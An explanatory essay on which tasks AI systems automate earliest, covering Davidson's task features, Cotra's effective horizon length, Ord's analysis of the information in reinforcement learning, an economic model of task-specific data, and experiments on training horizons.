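# Which Tasks Are Easiest for AI to Automate: Short-Horizon Training, Similarity to Pretraining, Demonstration Data and Memorised Information

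## The claim, its source and the training terms it uses

AI systems have taken over human tasks in an order that has little to do with how hard people find them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, claimed a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of the university's yearly survey of the field, reports that AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. The same survey reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged intelligence".

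Any list of current AI failures goes out of date quickly. When the clock test came out in 2025, The Decoder reported that the best model read only 13.3% of the clocks correctly. The top score had nearly quadrupled by the time of the Stanford survey. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a later review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, finds that simple errors no longer mark the boundary of what AI can do and that the remaining gaps are harder to describe. A rule about which kinds of task AI automates early might stay accurate for longer, if there is one.

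The best-known candidate is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily play checkers like an adult but could hardly see or move like a one-year-old. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that the pattern may come from the choice of examples. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find these tasks uninteresting and leave them out, so the remaining examples make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

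That is a good objection to the claim that difficulty for people predicts ease for machines. It is less effective against the weaker claim in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines correlate weakly at best. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Some other factor must determine which tasks are automated first if human difficulty does not.

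### Davidson's list

Tom Davidson offered one answer while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In a post of January 2023, Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, listed eight features of a task that should favour AI over people. Four of them concern what a model learns from:

- The model can learn the task from quick feedback, without waiting weeks or months to find out whether an attempt went well.
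- The task resembles what the model did in pretraining, which for a language model means predicting the next word of a text.
- Large amounts of training data are easy to get, for example because people have left records of themselves doing the task.
- Knowing a great many facts improves performance.

The other four are that the task benefits from constant attention without sleep or boredom, checking an answer is easier than producing one, the model does not have to transfer skills from a simulation to the physical world, and mistakes do little harm.

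These last four are possible confounders, because any of them could cause a task to be automated earlier and the effect could be wrongly attributed to one of the learning features. Quick feedback and easy checking are the hardest to separate, because a task with a program that marks answers automatically will tend to have both.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* has a slightly different list of nine features. It replaces mistakes doing little harm with the need for very high reliability, which driving has and drafting an email does not. It also adds that people build specialised systems for some tasks but not others. This addition makes the other features harder to test, because if AI companies choose to work on programming, AI will get better at programming whatever its other features.

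### The gap the list was meant to measure

Davidson wrote the list for one step in a forecast of how suddenly AI would transform the economy, not as a theory of automation. He asked how many years would pass between the point when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive work, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020, and the point when it could take over all of it. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, "readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging the work, and could finish both within a year if they made it a priority. A system that performs a task in a demonstration but needs five years of reorganisation around it does not count.

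He measured the distance in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

The features come in as a reason to think the gap is wide. If AI has large comparative advantages at some tasks, it can pick those off early while remaining far from able to do the rest. Davidson supported this with two comparisons:

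- Extrapolated scores of GPT models suggested that they would master some language benchmarks with four to five orders of magnitude less training compute than others.
- AlphaStar, a system that learned to play the video game StarCraft II, was about the size of the early language model GPT-1 (139 million parameters against 117 million) but took some 20,000 times as much compute to train.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of a single feature. Davidson attributed the AlphaStar difference partly to slower feedback, but also to noisier data and a training scheme in which many versions of the system played each other. The benchmark comparison included a text-completion test, which is nearly the same task as pretraining, and dropping it reduced the estimated gap to about four orders of magnitude. This is weak evidence, from a single benchmark, that resemblance to pretraining matters.

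Davidson's largest figure for the gap came from slow feedback. If ten-second feedback were enough for the first 20% of tasks and the rest needed a month, the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude, because a month is roughly 260,000 times as long as ten seconds. Yet he gave this argument a weight of only 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, calling the usefulness of the underlying concept debatable, while he gave the differences between domains a 4. He lowered his estimate because of comparisons of brain size and intelligence and the practical difficulty of automating half a job. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* fairly describes the inputs as "hand-wavy considerations", and Davidson's own wording is hardly more confident. He listed plausible mechanisms but did not test them one by one.

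### Erdil's argument from difficulty

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, reached a similar view by different reasoning in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He distinguished two ways to forecast: extrapolating from what AI does now, and estimating from first principles how difficult a task is. The second method considers how much computation the human brain uses for the task, how much training data exists, and how hard it is to get a reward signal (a score for how well the model did).

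Erdil granted that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do passably, but he thought its record was poor for tasks AI cannot do at all. An influential 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to a programmer's ability to write down rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems whose workings nobody had written down. A 2016 table of what AI could do by the computer scientist Andrew Ng left out question answering, programming and mathematics.

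Frey and Osborne had also expected computers to do well where success is easy to measure. Erdil agrees that clear specifications matter, but for a different reason, which is that they let a model improve through reinforcement learning. A feature can therefore still predict automation after its original explanation has failed, which is a reason to be wary of taking a correlation as proof of a mechanism.

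Erdil proposes that AI will first match people where it has the larger advantage in data and the smaller disadvantage in algorithms. Davidson's list overlaps with the point about data but does not include the one about algorithms. Evolution has had a very long time to refine sight and movement and very little to refine scientific reasoning, so Erdil expects science to be more open to automation than its difficulty for people suggests. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the failures of extrapolation do not by themselves show that his alternative is right. The proposal also does not commit him to expecting full automation soon. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away.

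### Three ways a model learns

Both arguments lean on how training works, and a present-day language model goes through three kinds of it.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) in a vast amount of text from the tokens before it. Given "The tenant shall pay the rent on the first day of each", it should assign a high probability to "month". Training compares each prediction with the token that comes next in the text and adjusts the model, so every token provides feedback and no person has to mark the answers.

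Imitation of demonstrations applies the same kind of prediction to records of people or programs doing a task. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, gives a small example using the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He wrote each solved puzzle as a sentence with 16 tokens for the starting board, one token for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. By learning to continue these sentences, a model learns to choose moves. It needs many solved puzzles to learn from, and for many human tasks nobody has kept equivalent records.

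Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. One complete attempt is called an episode. Mathematics suits this method because its answers are either right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Models have since solved research problems that no human had solved, and Mint attributes this progress partly to mathematics having right or wrong answers. Imitation and reinforcement learning together make up most of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining.

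### Two meanings of "horizon"

The training horizon is how much a model must do before the results show whether a change to the model helped. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting framework Davidson extended, quantified this as the "effective horizon length". The horizon can be as short as one token in pretraining, while in reinforcement learning it may be a whole episode, or many episodes if the scores are noisy.

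METR, an AI testing organisation, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains this as how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months, and perhaps as fast as every three months for models released after 2024. The figure does not apply to work in general. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that time horizons differ greatly between domains, which is one reason many ten-minute jobs remain unautomated.

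A task's length on METR's scale can be very different from its training horizon. Suppose a bug takes an engineer four hours to fix. A model might attempt the repair in ten minutes, and automatic tests might return a result a minute later. This is a four-hour task on METR's scale, but the training signal arrives after eleven minutes. By contrast, a lawyer may write a contract clause in five minutes, but the training signal may not arrive until the parties fall out three years later and learn whether the clause was any good.

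Time horizons can rise without developers having learned to train on slow feedback, because they may instead have found longer tasks that still give quick feedback. Davidson's explanation makes it easy to confuse task length with feedback delay, since he describes short and long horizons by how long the model must "think" about each piece of data.

### Four tasks

Four jobs differ enough on these features to be useful examples. The entries below are judgements based on the definitions, and a few are open to dispute.

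| Feature | Fixing a bug that has tests | Drafting a contract | Folding laundry | Running a company for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Yes, in minutes | No, flaws may take years to surface | Yes, in minutes | No, months or more |
| Resembles pretraining | Yes, code is text | Yes | No, it is movement | Partly, through emails and plans |
| Recorded examples | Very many | Many, though often private | Few that record a robot's movements | Few complete ones |
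| Memorised facts help | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Somewhat |
| Constant attention helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to check | Yes | Partly, by a lawyer | Yes | No |
| No transfer from simulation | Yes | Yes | No, if training is simulated | No, if training is simulated |
| Cheap mistakes | Yes, before release | No | Yes | No |

The contract example has nearly all the features that make a task easy to automate, but it lacks quick feedback. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes this point about legal reasoning in general. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but no system can write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which were good.

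Laundry is nearly the opposite case, since anyone can see the result but a language model has little to draw on. Household tasks like it also show how much robots' performance can drop outside simulation. Robots complete 89.4% of the tasks on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, while Stanford HAI puts their success rate on real household tasks at 12%. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, so simulation may not explain the whole gap.

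The company is the hardest example to learn from. One Useful Thing asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects were getting money, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. Nobody can know for a year whether the business will earn $20,000, so a developer who wanted to train on that outcome would have to wait that long.

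Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with tests attached, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Quick feedback is only one possible explanation, because the task also has every other feature in the table, and AI companies have put great effort into it. Memorised information could account for part of the rise, since the benchmark takes its bugs from public code whose fixes are also public. Someone who thought only one of the eight features mattered would have predicted success at coding, whichever feature they chose.

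Separating the effects of these features requires tasks that score well on some and badly on others. Drafting contracts and folding shirts are a partial example. If AI drafts reliable contracts long before it folds shirts, quick feedback cannot be the only feature that makes a task easy to automate. The comparison is imperfect, though, because folding a shirt also requires a body.

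## What theory says about delayed feedback and task-specific data

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much slow feedback adds to the cost of training a model. Others have worked out what would happen to the economy if examples of one task did little to help a model learn another.

### Cotra's effective horizon length

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when AI might transform the economy, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model. Copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimate depended heavily on the effective horizon length, her measure of the training horizon. Davidson later built on this calculation.

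Her full definition, reprinted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, is "how much data the model must process (on average) to tell", to a chosen degree of confidence, whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra measured the data in subjective seconds. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, a subjective second is the amount of data a person takes in during one second, which for text is three or four words. A model that reads 3,500 words in one second of real time has therefore processed about a thousand subjective seconds of data.

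Luck and rare events lengthen the horizon, as slow consequences do. When luck decides much of the outcome, as in poker, a model has to play many hands before its winnings separate good play from bad. Some situations are rare but very important, such as a child running into the road, and a driving model may cover a long distance before it meets one.

Cotra's formula for the computation needed is:

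Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

The model performs F arithmetic operations (FLOP) per subjective second, and the effective horizon length is H subjective seconds, so each data point takes F × H FLOP. Training requires K × P^α data points, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and K and α are constants that determine how the data requirement grows with model size.

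In one example, Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. She assumed 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, a K of 1,700 and an α of 0.8. That works out at about 65 billion data points. With a horizon of one hour, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million at a compute price she called optimistic for 2020. The table below changes only the horizon.

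| Horizon | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at Cotra's price | Experience the model goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10²¹ | $65,000 | 2,000 years |
| 10 seconds | 6.5 × 10²² | $650,000 | 21,000 years |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | $230 million | 7 million years |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | $170 billion | 5 billion years |

Lengthening each data point from ten seconds to a month multiplies the training compute by about 260,000, the ratio behind Davidson's largest estimate. But the calculation assumes that the model needs 65 billion data points whether each lasts a second or a month. This is a strong assumption, because a month of work contains much more to learn from than a second of it, if the training method can extract it, and people do not need billions of months to learn a job. Jacob Hilton and colleagues later examined how longer horizons increase the compute needed by adding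 variance to training.

The formula also omits time spent waiting for outcomes. H measures only how much the model processes, and a model that drafts a contract processes just a few minutes' worth of text before the parties sign. Cotra noted that a developer might not need to run the model while the consequences play out. If a simulator can work out those consequences with little computation, the effective horizon could be much shorter than the task. Nobody has a simulator for commercial disputes, though, so a developer who wanted to train on real outcomes would still have to wait years for them, even without running the model in the meantime.

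### Which tasks have long horizons

Cotra assumed that the transformative model would have about as many parameters as the human brain has synapses, and she split the possible horizons into three bands. Training with a one-year horizon takes about ten million times as much compute as training with a 32-second one.

| Band | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
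| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. According to Epoch AI, she gave the short band a weight of 15%, the medium band 30% and the long band 20%, and gave the rest to other ways of making the estimate.

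She guessed that models trained on short horizons could take over, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people did in 2020. Her main example was customer service calls. A developer would pretrain a model on general text, train it further on call transcripts, and then use reinforcement learning on ratings of the service. The horizon could hardly be longer than a call, which often lasts a few minutes. She expected it to be much shorter, because much of the training would go into producing sensible English, where feedback comes at nearly every token, and because the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

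Cotra's other candidates included coding, personal and research assistance, and repetitive factory work such as folding and tying knots. The coding prediction looks very good six years later. Robots have done much less well at handling objects, at least in homes, where they still fail at most tasks. Folding a shirt gives feedback about as quickly as fixing a bug, so a short horizon is evidently not enough by itself to make a task one of the first to be automated. Cotra claimed only that researchers could set up such work as a short-horizon problem, and she left open whether anyone could afford to train on it.

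The long band was for abilities such as learning new skills on the job. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. A model that could replace a scientist would have to learn far more efficiently than GPT-3 did. Cotra thought developers would probably have to train for this ability directly, and that it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models was the better learner. She based this on an analogy with natural selection, which had worked on animals over generations of about that length, and offered it as a "naive" default that other considerations could overturn.

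She raised several of those considerations herself, including that recorded examples can stand in for quick feedback. A model trained on transcripts of experts' work can imitate what they did on the first day of a project without waiting to see how the project ended, because their choices already reflect what they learned from earlier projects. People who understand the work can also reward good early decisions directly, much as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth. Davidson lists demonstration data and quick feedback as separate features, but on this reasoning quick feedback matters less for a task with plenty of demonstration data.

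Developers might also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain them to reach a decision that would take a person weeks. The long-range part of a task may be simple, or may not need to be done well. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

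Most tasks mix short-horizon and long-horizon skills, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. If 99% of the data points last a second and 1% last a month, the average is about seven hours, so the rare long examples account for nearly all the training compute. Cotra also tried a pattern in which 80% of the data goes to one-second skills, 80% of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average is then only 15 minutes, but replacing 80% with 20% raises it to 4.4 years. She had no evidence to settle which pattern is closer to the truth.

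AI companies cannot easily produce long training examples in bulk. The AI Futures Project points out that a billion video games of ten hours each would take ten billion hours to play. It guesses that about 90% of training is next-token prediction, 9% is simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% is everything else. These figures are illustrative, since companies do not publish the real ones.

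### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2052. That now looks too late to most forecasters, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), but the main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, not in anything to do with horizons. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's later data showed an improvement of about 200% a year. Including more chips, more spending and longer training runs, effective compute grew 10.7-fold annually. When John Crox put these numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the estimated date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

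Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and her estimate relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

She set the formula's constant α at 0.8, based on research from 2020. According to the discussion under her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, the 2022 "Chinchilla" study put it at 1, which means that data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Large models therefore need more data than she assumed. This doesn't change the ratio between a short horizon and a long one, because H multiplies everything else.

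Alexander's discussion of the horizons is less convincing because it confuses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can do, with Cotra's training horizons. He takes METR's finding that AI can already do tasks lasting an hour or more as ruling out Cotra's short band, since these models are not yet transformative. If anything, the success of models trained mostly on short horizons suggests that long tasks need less long-horizon training than Cotra feared.

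He also argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude of compute. The medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, or about seven years of growth at 10.7-fold a year. A seven-year difference is a modest correction to the date of transformative AI, but it is very large when predicting the order in which AI will take over different tasks.

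*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that averaging several estimates cancels out random errors but does not help if the method is unsound. This objection also applies to the horizon bands. A model that gives a plausible date after one correction could still be wrong about horizons, because another error could offset that one.

### How much a model can learn from one score

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a similar concern in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares how much information, measured in bits, a model could learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

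GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 had about 100,000. Picking one token from a list that long takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model could learn from seeing the next token. The true amount is lower because some tokens are much more common than others and because the earlier text helps predict the next token. A model that has read "the first day of each" learns almost nothing from seeing "month". Ord estimates that the next token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity by the number of tokens it trained on and also gets about 3 bits per token.

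In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model receives at most one bit of information after each complete attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour or two use a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token.

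A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the score provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits on average, which is highest at a success rate of 50%. When a model almost always fails, one more failure provides very little information.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Bits per token in a 10,000-token episode | Episodes needed for one bit |
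|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 12 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also learns only 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord points out that this could make it expensive to train a competent model to the very high reliability that many practical uses need.

Ord gives several reasons to discount his comparison. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while information about whether it completed its task is nearly always useful. If only one pretraining bit in 30,000 were relevant to fixing software, pretraining would lose its entire advantage over 10,000-token episodes for that purpose.

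Partial credit is another way to give a model more information per attempt. A developer could score a program by how many of ten tests it passes, or use a score with decimals. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score, however detailed. Even ten bits from 10,000 tokens would be 3,000 times less information per token than pretraining gives. Someone also has to know what counts as partial success, which is easier for a program with ten separate functions than for a mathematical proof with a gap in the middle.

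Developers can also use a curriculum, starting with short tasks and lengthening them as the model improves. The h1 experiment did this with chains of short problems. A curriculum keeps the success rate from falling close to zero, and the model does much of its learning on short episodes, which need less compute. It does not reduce the compute needed for the last stage, since the longest tasks still need the longest episodes, unless the model can generalise from the shorter ones.

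Reinforcement learning may also become more efficient, or may already be more efficient than the bit counts suggest. METR, quoted by the AI Futures Project, has proposed that post-training could be a cheaper way than pretraining to lengthen the tasks a model can do. METR offered this as a possible explanation for faster progress since 2024 but did not measure it directly. Another explanation, from a comment under *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, is that companies had hardly used reinforcement learning on language models before, so the first large increases were easy to make.

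Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds because a small amount of information can be enough to master a narrow task. DeepMind trained systems that far surpassed people at Go and many Atari games, but its Go program could not have played tic-tac-toe against a child, and training on one Atari game usually made a system worse at learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, improved models at thousands of things that nobody had in mind. Ord expects progress to become narrower as companies rely more on reinforcement learning. If so, AI will improve faster at the tasks that companies choose to train on than at similar tasks that they ignore. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the Atari and Go systems are weak evidence for it because they did not start from a pretrained language model.

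### Why rewards become rare on long tasks

Even a 50% success rate may be hard to reach on a long task. Suppose a task has h steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is p^h.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
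| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right needs about 150 attempts to succeed once at a 500-step task, and about 23,000 at a 1,000-step task. Until it succeeds, a pass-or-fail score gives it almost nothing to learn from.

This makes Ord's problem worse. Suppose each step takes 100 tokens. A 69-step task succeeds half the time, so an attempt yields one bit for 6,900 tokens. A 500-step task rarely succeeds, so an attempt yields only 0.06 bits for 50,000 tokens. The task is about seven times as long, but the information per token falls by a factor of about 130.

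The same arithmetic means that the obstacle can disappear quickly. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step raises success at 500 steps from under 1% to 61%. The model then succeeds often enough to learn from a task on which training was hopeless, even though the reward comes no sooner. Better pretraining or practice on shorter tasks could have this effect. This may be one reason why METR's time horizons have grown so fast.

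Real mistakes are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. A programmer who makes an error often notices and repairs it. If a model repaired nine of every ten mistakes, a 99% success rate per step would act like 99.9%. But a model can also misunderstand a task at the start and then get everything wrong. If it misunderstood half its tasks and made no errors on the others, it would succeed 50% of the time at any length, and its average error rate per step would be very misleading. The AI Futures Project describes Claude repeatedly getting stuck in loops while playing Pokémon, a clear case of one mistake leading to the next.

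### When examples of a task make it cheap to automate

A model needs less training on long episodes if it can imitate people, but this is possible only for tasks where suitable records exist. *Data-Driven Automation*, by the MIT economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), considers where these records come from and how they affect the economy. The paper assumes that data is a by-product of work. Each time someone does a task, the stock of data about it grows, which makes capital (here including computers running AI) more productive at that task. Each task has its own stock because data on one task, such as financial modelling, is of little help with another, such as robotic surgery.

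Capital and labour are perfect substitutes within each task, so producers use whichever costs less per unit of output. A task counts as automated once capital is cheaper, which is a different standard from whether AI can do it. If a machine could do a job perfectly well but cost too much to run, people would still do it.

Two tasks with invented numbers show how this works. A person costs $40 an hour and can answer one customer complaint or assess one insurance claim in that time. A machine costs $20 an hour and completes 0.1 × √n tasks in that time, where n is the number of records, in thousands, that it can learn from. Because of the square root, each extra record raises output by less than the one before.

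- **Complaints:** With 100,000 records, the machine answers one an hour at a cost of $20. It is cheaper than a person, so firms automate the task.
- **Claims:** With 4,000 records, the machine assesses one claim every five hours at a cost of $100. People keep the work until there are 25,000 records, when the costs are equal.

If people assess enough claims to add 1,000 records a year, they keep the work for another 21 years. Their assessments become the data that eventually allows AI to replace them, which is why the economists say that labour "trains its own replacement".

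Now suppose the two tasks are similar enough for ten complaint records to be worth as much as one claim record. The claims machine effectively starts with 14,000 records. If the stock of complaint records grows by 50,000 a year, the machine gains the equivalent of another 5,000 claim records annually and catches up in under two years. Farboodi and colleagues call this a spillover. Automation can spread from one task to a similar one, and from there to a third that has nothing in common with the first.

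The full model has a continuous range of tasks, and wages and the price of capital adjust as automation proceeds. Without spillovers, the outcome depends on how easily buyers can replace the output of one task with that of another. If they need some of everything, people keep doing the tasks with little data, data on those tasks slowly accumulates, and capital eventually takes over nearly all of them. If buyers can switch easily and returns to data diminish slowly enough, production shifts towards tasks that already have plenty of data, and the others may remain human work permanently. Spillovers that link every task to every other, even indirectly, lead to full automation in both cases.

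Full automation still takes a very long time. When the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people perform falls as a power law, which is much slower than exponential decline. For example, suppose people perform half of all tasks in year 10. If their share halves every ten years, it is 0.1% by year 100. If it follows a simple power law, falling in proportion to one over the number of years, it is still 5%. Capital could do the remaining tasks, but not cheaply enough. This result depends on capital being fixed. When the economists let it accumulate, growth becomes explosive.

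These conclusions are about a model, and its assumptions include several of the features most relevant to the order of automation. The economists assume that data is specific to tasks, that it never loses its value, and that it spills over more between similar tasks. To motivate the first assumption, they cite companies that tune AI systems on call transcripts and legal cases. They also assume that useful data comes automatically from doing a task, whereas in practice somebody has to record the work, as some firms have begun to do.

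This account has no obvious place for slow feedback. In it, a law firm that drafts a thousand contracts adds a thousand contracts to its data, whether or not anyone knows which ones were good. That may be reasonable if the aim is to imitate competent lawyers, but it is less reasonable if the aim is to outperform them, because the model then needs data on how the contracts turned out.

The strength of the spillovers is hardest to guess, and it may depend on the training method. Pretraining on text about one subject plainly helps with others. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning transfers less, a company could use it to train a model that answers complaints superbly but has learned little about insurance claims.

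## Training experiments that lengthen the wait for feedback

Cotra's formula makes the total compute needed for training proportional to the horizon, so a task with a horizon a thousand times as long should take a thousand times as much compute to learn. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* on a very simple task, reading handwritten digits.

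### Adding a horizon to a task that has none

In one experiment, a model sees a random digit from MNIST, a standard set of images, and names it. It immediately gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each digit is unrelated to the last, so the task itself has no delay in feedback.

Hilton and colleagues created a horizon by changing how the training algorithm assigns credit. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the rewards that follow it, multiplying a reward's weight by γ, the discount rate, for each step of delay. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon, and varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, so each answer's credit also depends on the rewards for hundreds of later digits, which it could not have affected.

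This misplaced credit is pure noise, and its size is easy to work out. A reward k steps later has weight γ^k, and independent noise adds up in proportion to the squares of the weights. The extra variance is therefore proportional to γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, which equals γ²/(1 − γ²). Substituting the formula for γ gives (h + 1/h − 2)/4. The result in the paper has the same form:

Gradient variance ≈ Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

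The gradient is the adjustment training makes to the model after a batch of attempts, and its variance measures how much luck affects that adjustment. Σ is the noise the task has at any horizon, and Π sets how much noise the misplaced credit adds. Both are matrices, but treating them as ordinary numbers gives the right idea. The bracket is zero when h is 1 and close to h when h is large.

Doubling the batch size halves the variance, so a developer can offset the extra noise by collecting more samples. The number of samples needed is a fixed amount plus an amount that grows roughly in proportion to h. The table uses invented values of 100 for Σ and 1 for Π.

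| Horizon h | Fixed part | Part due to the horizon | Cost relative to h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 8 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 998 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,998 | 101 |

Increasing the horizon from 1 to 10 raises the amount of training needed by only 8%, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies that amount by about nine. Under Cotra's formula, the amount would grow tenfold in both cases. Her formula is a good approximation once the horizon is so long that the part of the training that doesn't depend on it hardly matters. Hilton and colleagues did not know whether any realistic tasks have horizons that long.

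To test the prediction, Hilton and colleagues counted how many digits models of different sizes had to see before they got 99% right. The counts followed the predicted line closely overall, but less well for larger models and at short horizons. At very short horizons, the counts even fell as h increased, which contradicts the theory. The researchers suspected poorly tuned training settings, such as the learning rate schedule. Because the fixed part matters most at short horizons, the experiment gives stronger evidence for the eventual growth in proportion to h than for the size of the fixed part.

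The bigger limitation is that the steps were independent. No digit depended on an earlier answer and a reward was available at every step, so the model never had to explore. By contrast, someone learning to play chess has to find a winning sequence of moves before they can learn from having won. Cotra meant effective horizon to include rare and noisy rewards as well as delay, but this experiment tests only how hard it is to work out which action earned the reward.

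Hilton and colleagues also trained models on a one-on-one version of Dota 2. For a model of the same size, compute-efficient training took about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on digits with h = 1. A longer horizon is a plausible reason, but the two tasks also differ in almost every other way.

### Robots that do not improve with more data

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found that more data did not make up for a longer horizon in several standard methods of offline reinforcement learning. In these methods, a model learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything for itself. Noise therefore cannot be the only problem with longer horizons, because more data would make up for it.

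The experiments used four hard tasks for simulated robots: rearranging eight cubes, solving two versions of a button-pressing puzzle called Lights Out, and walking a humanoid body through a giant maze. Scripts produced the training records by having the robots move cubes, press buttons or wander at random. The records contained between 1 million and 1 billion steps, and the largest were 1,000 times the usual size.

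Park and colleagues made everything as easy as they could except the sequence of decisions. The models received exact positions instead of camera images, and the tests left out goals that might require behaviour not found in the recorded data. Even so, none of the four standard methods solved all four tasks with a billion steps of data, and all of them failed completely at the task with eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100%. A network about 35 times as large, with 591 million parameters, took eight days to train and did better on some tasks but did not master them.

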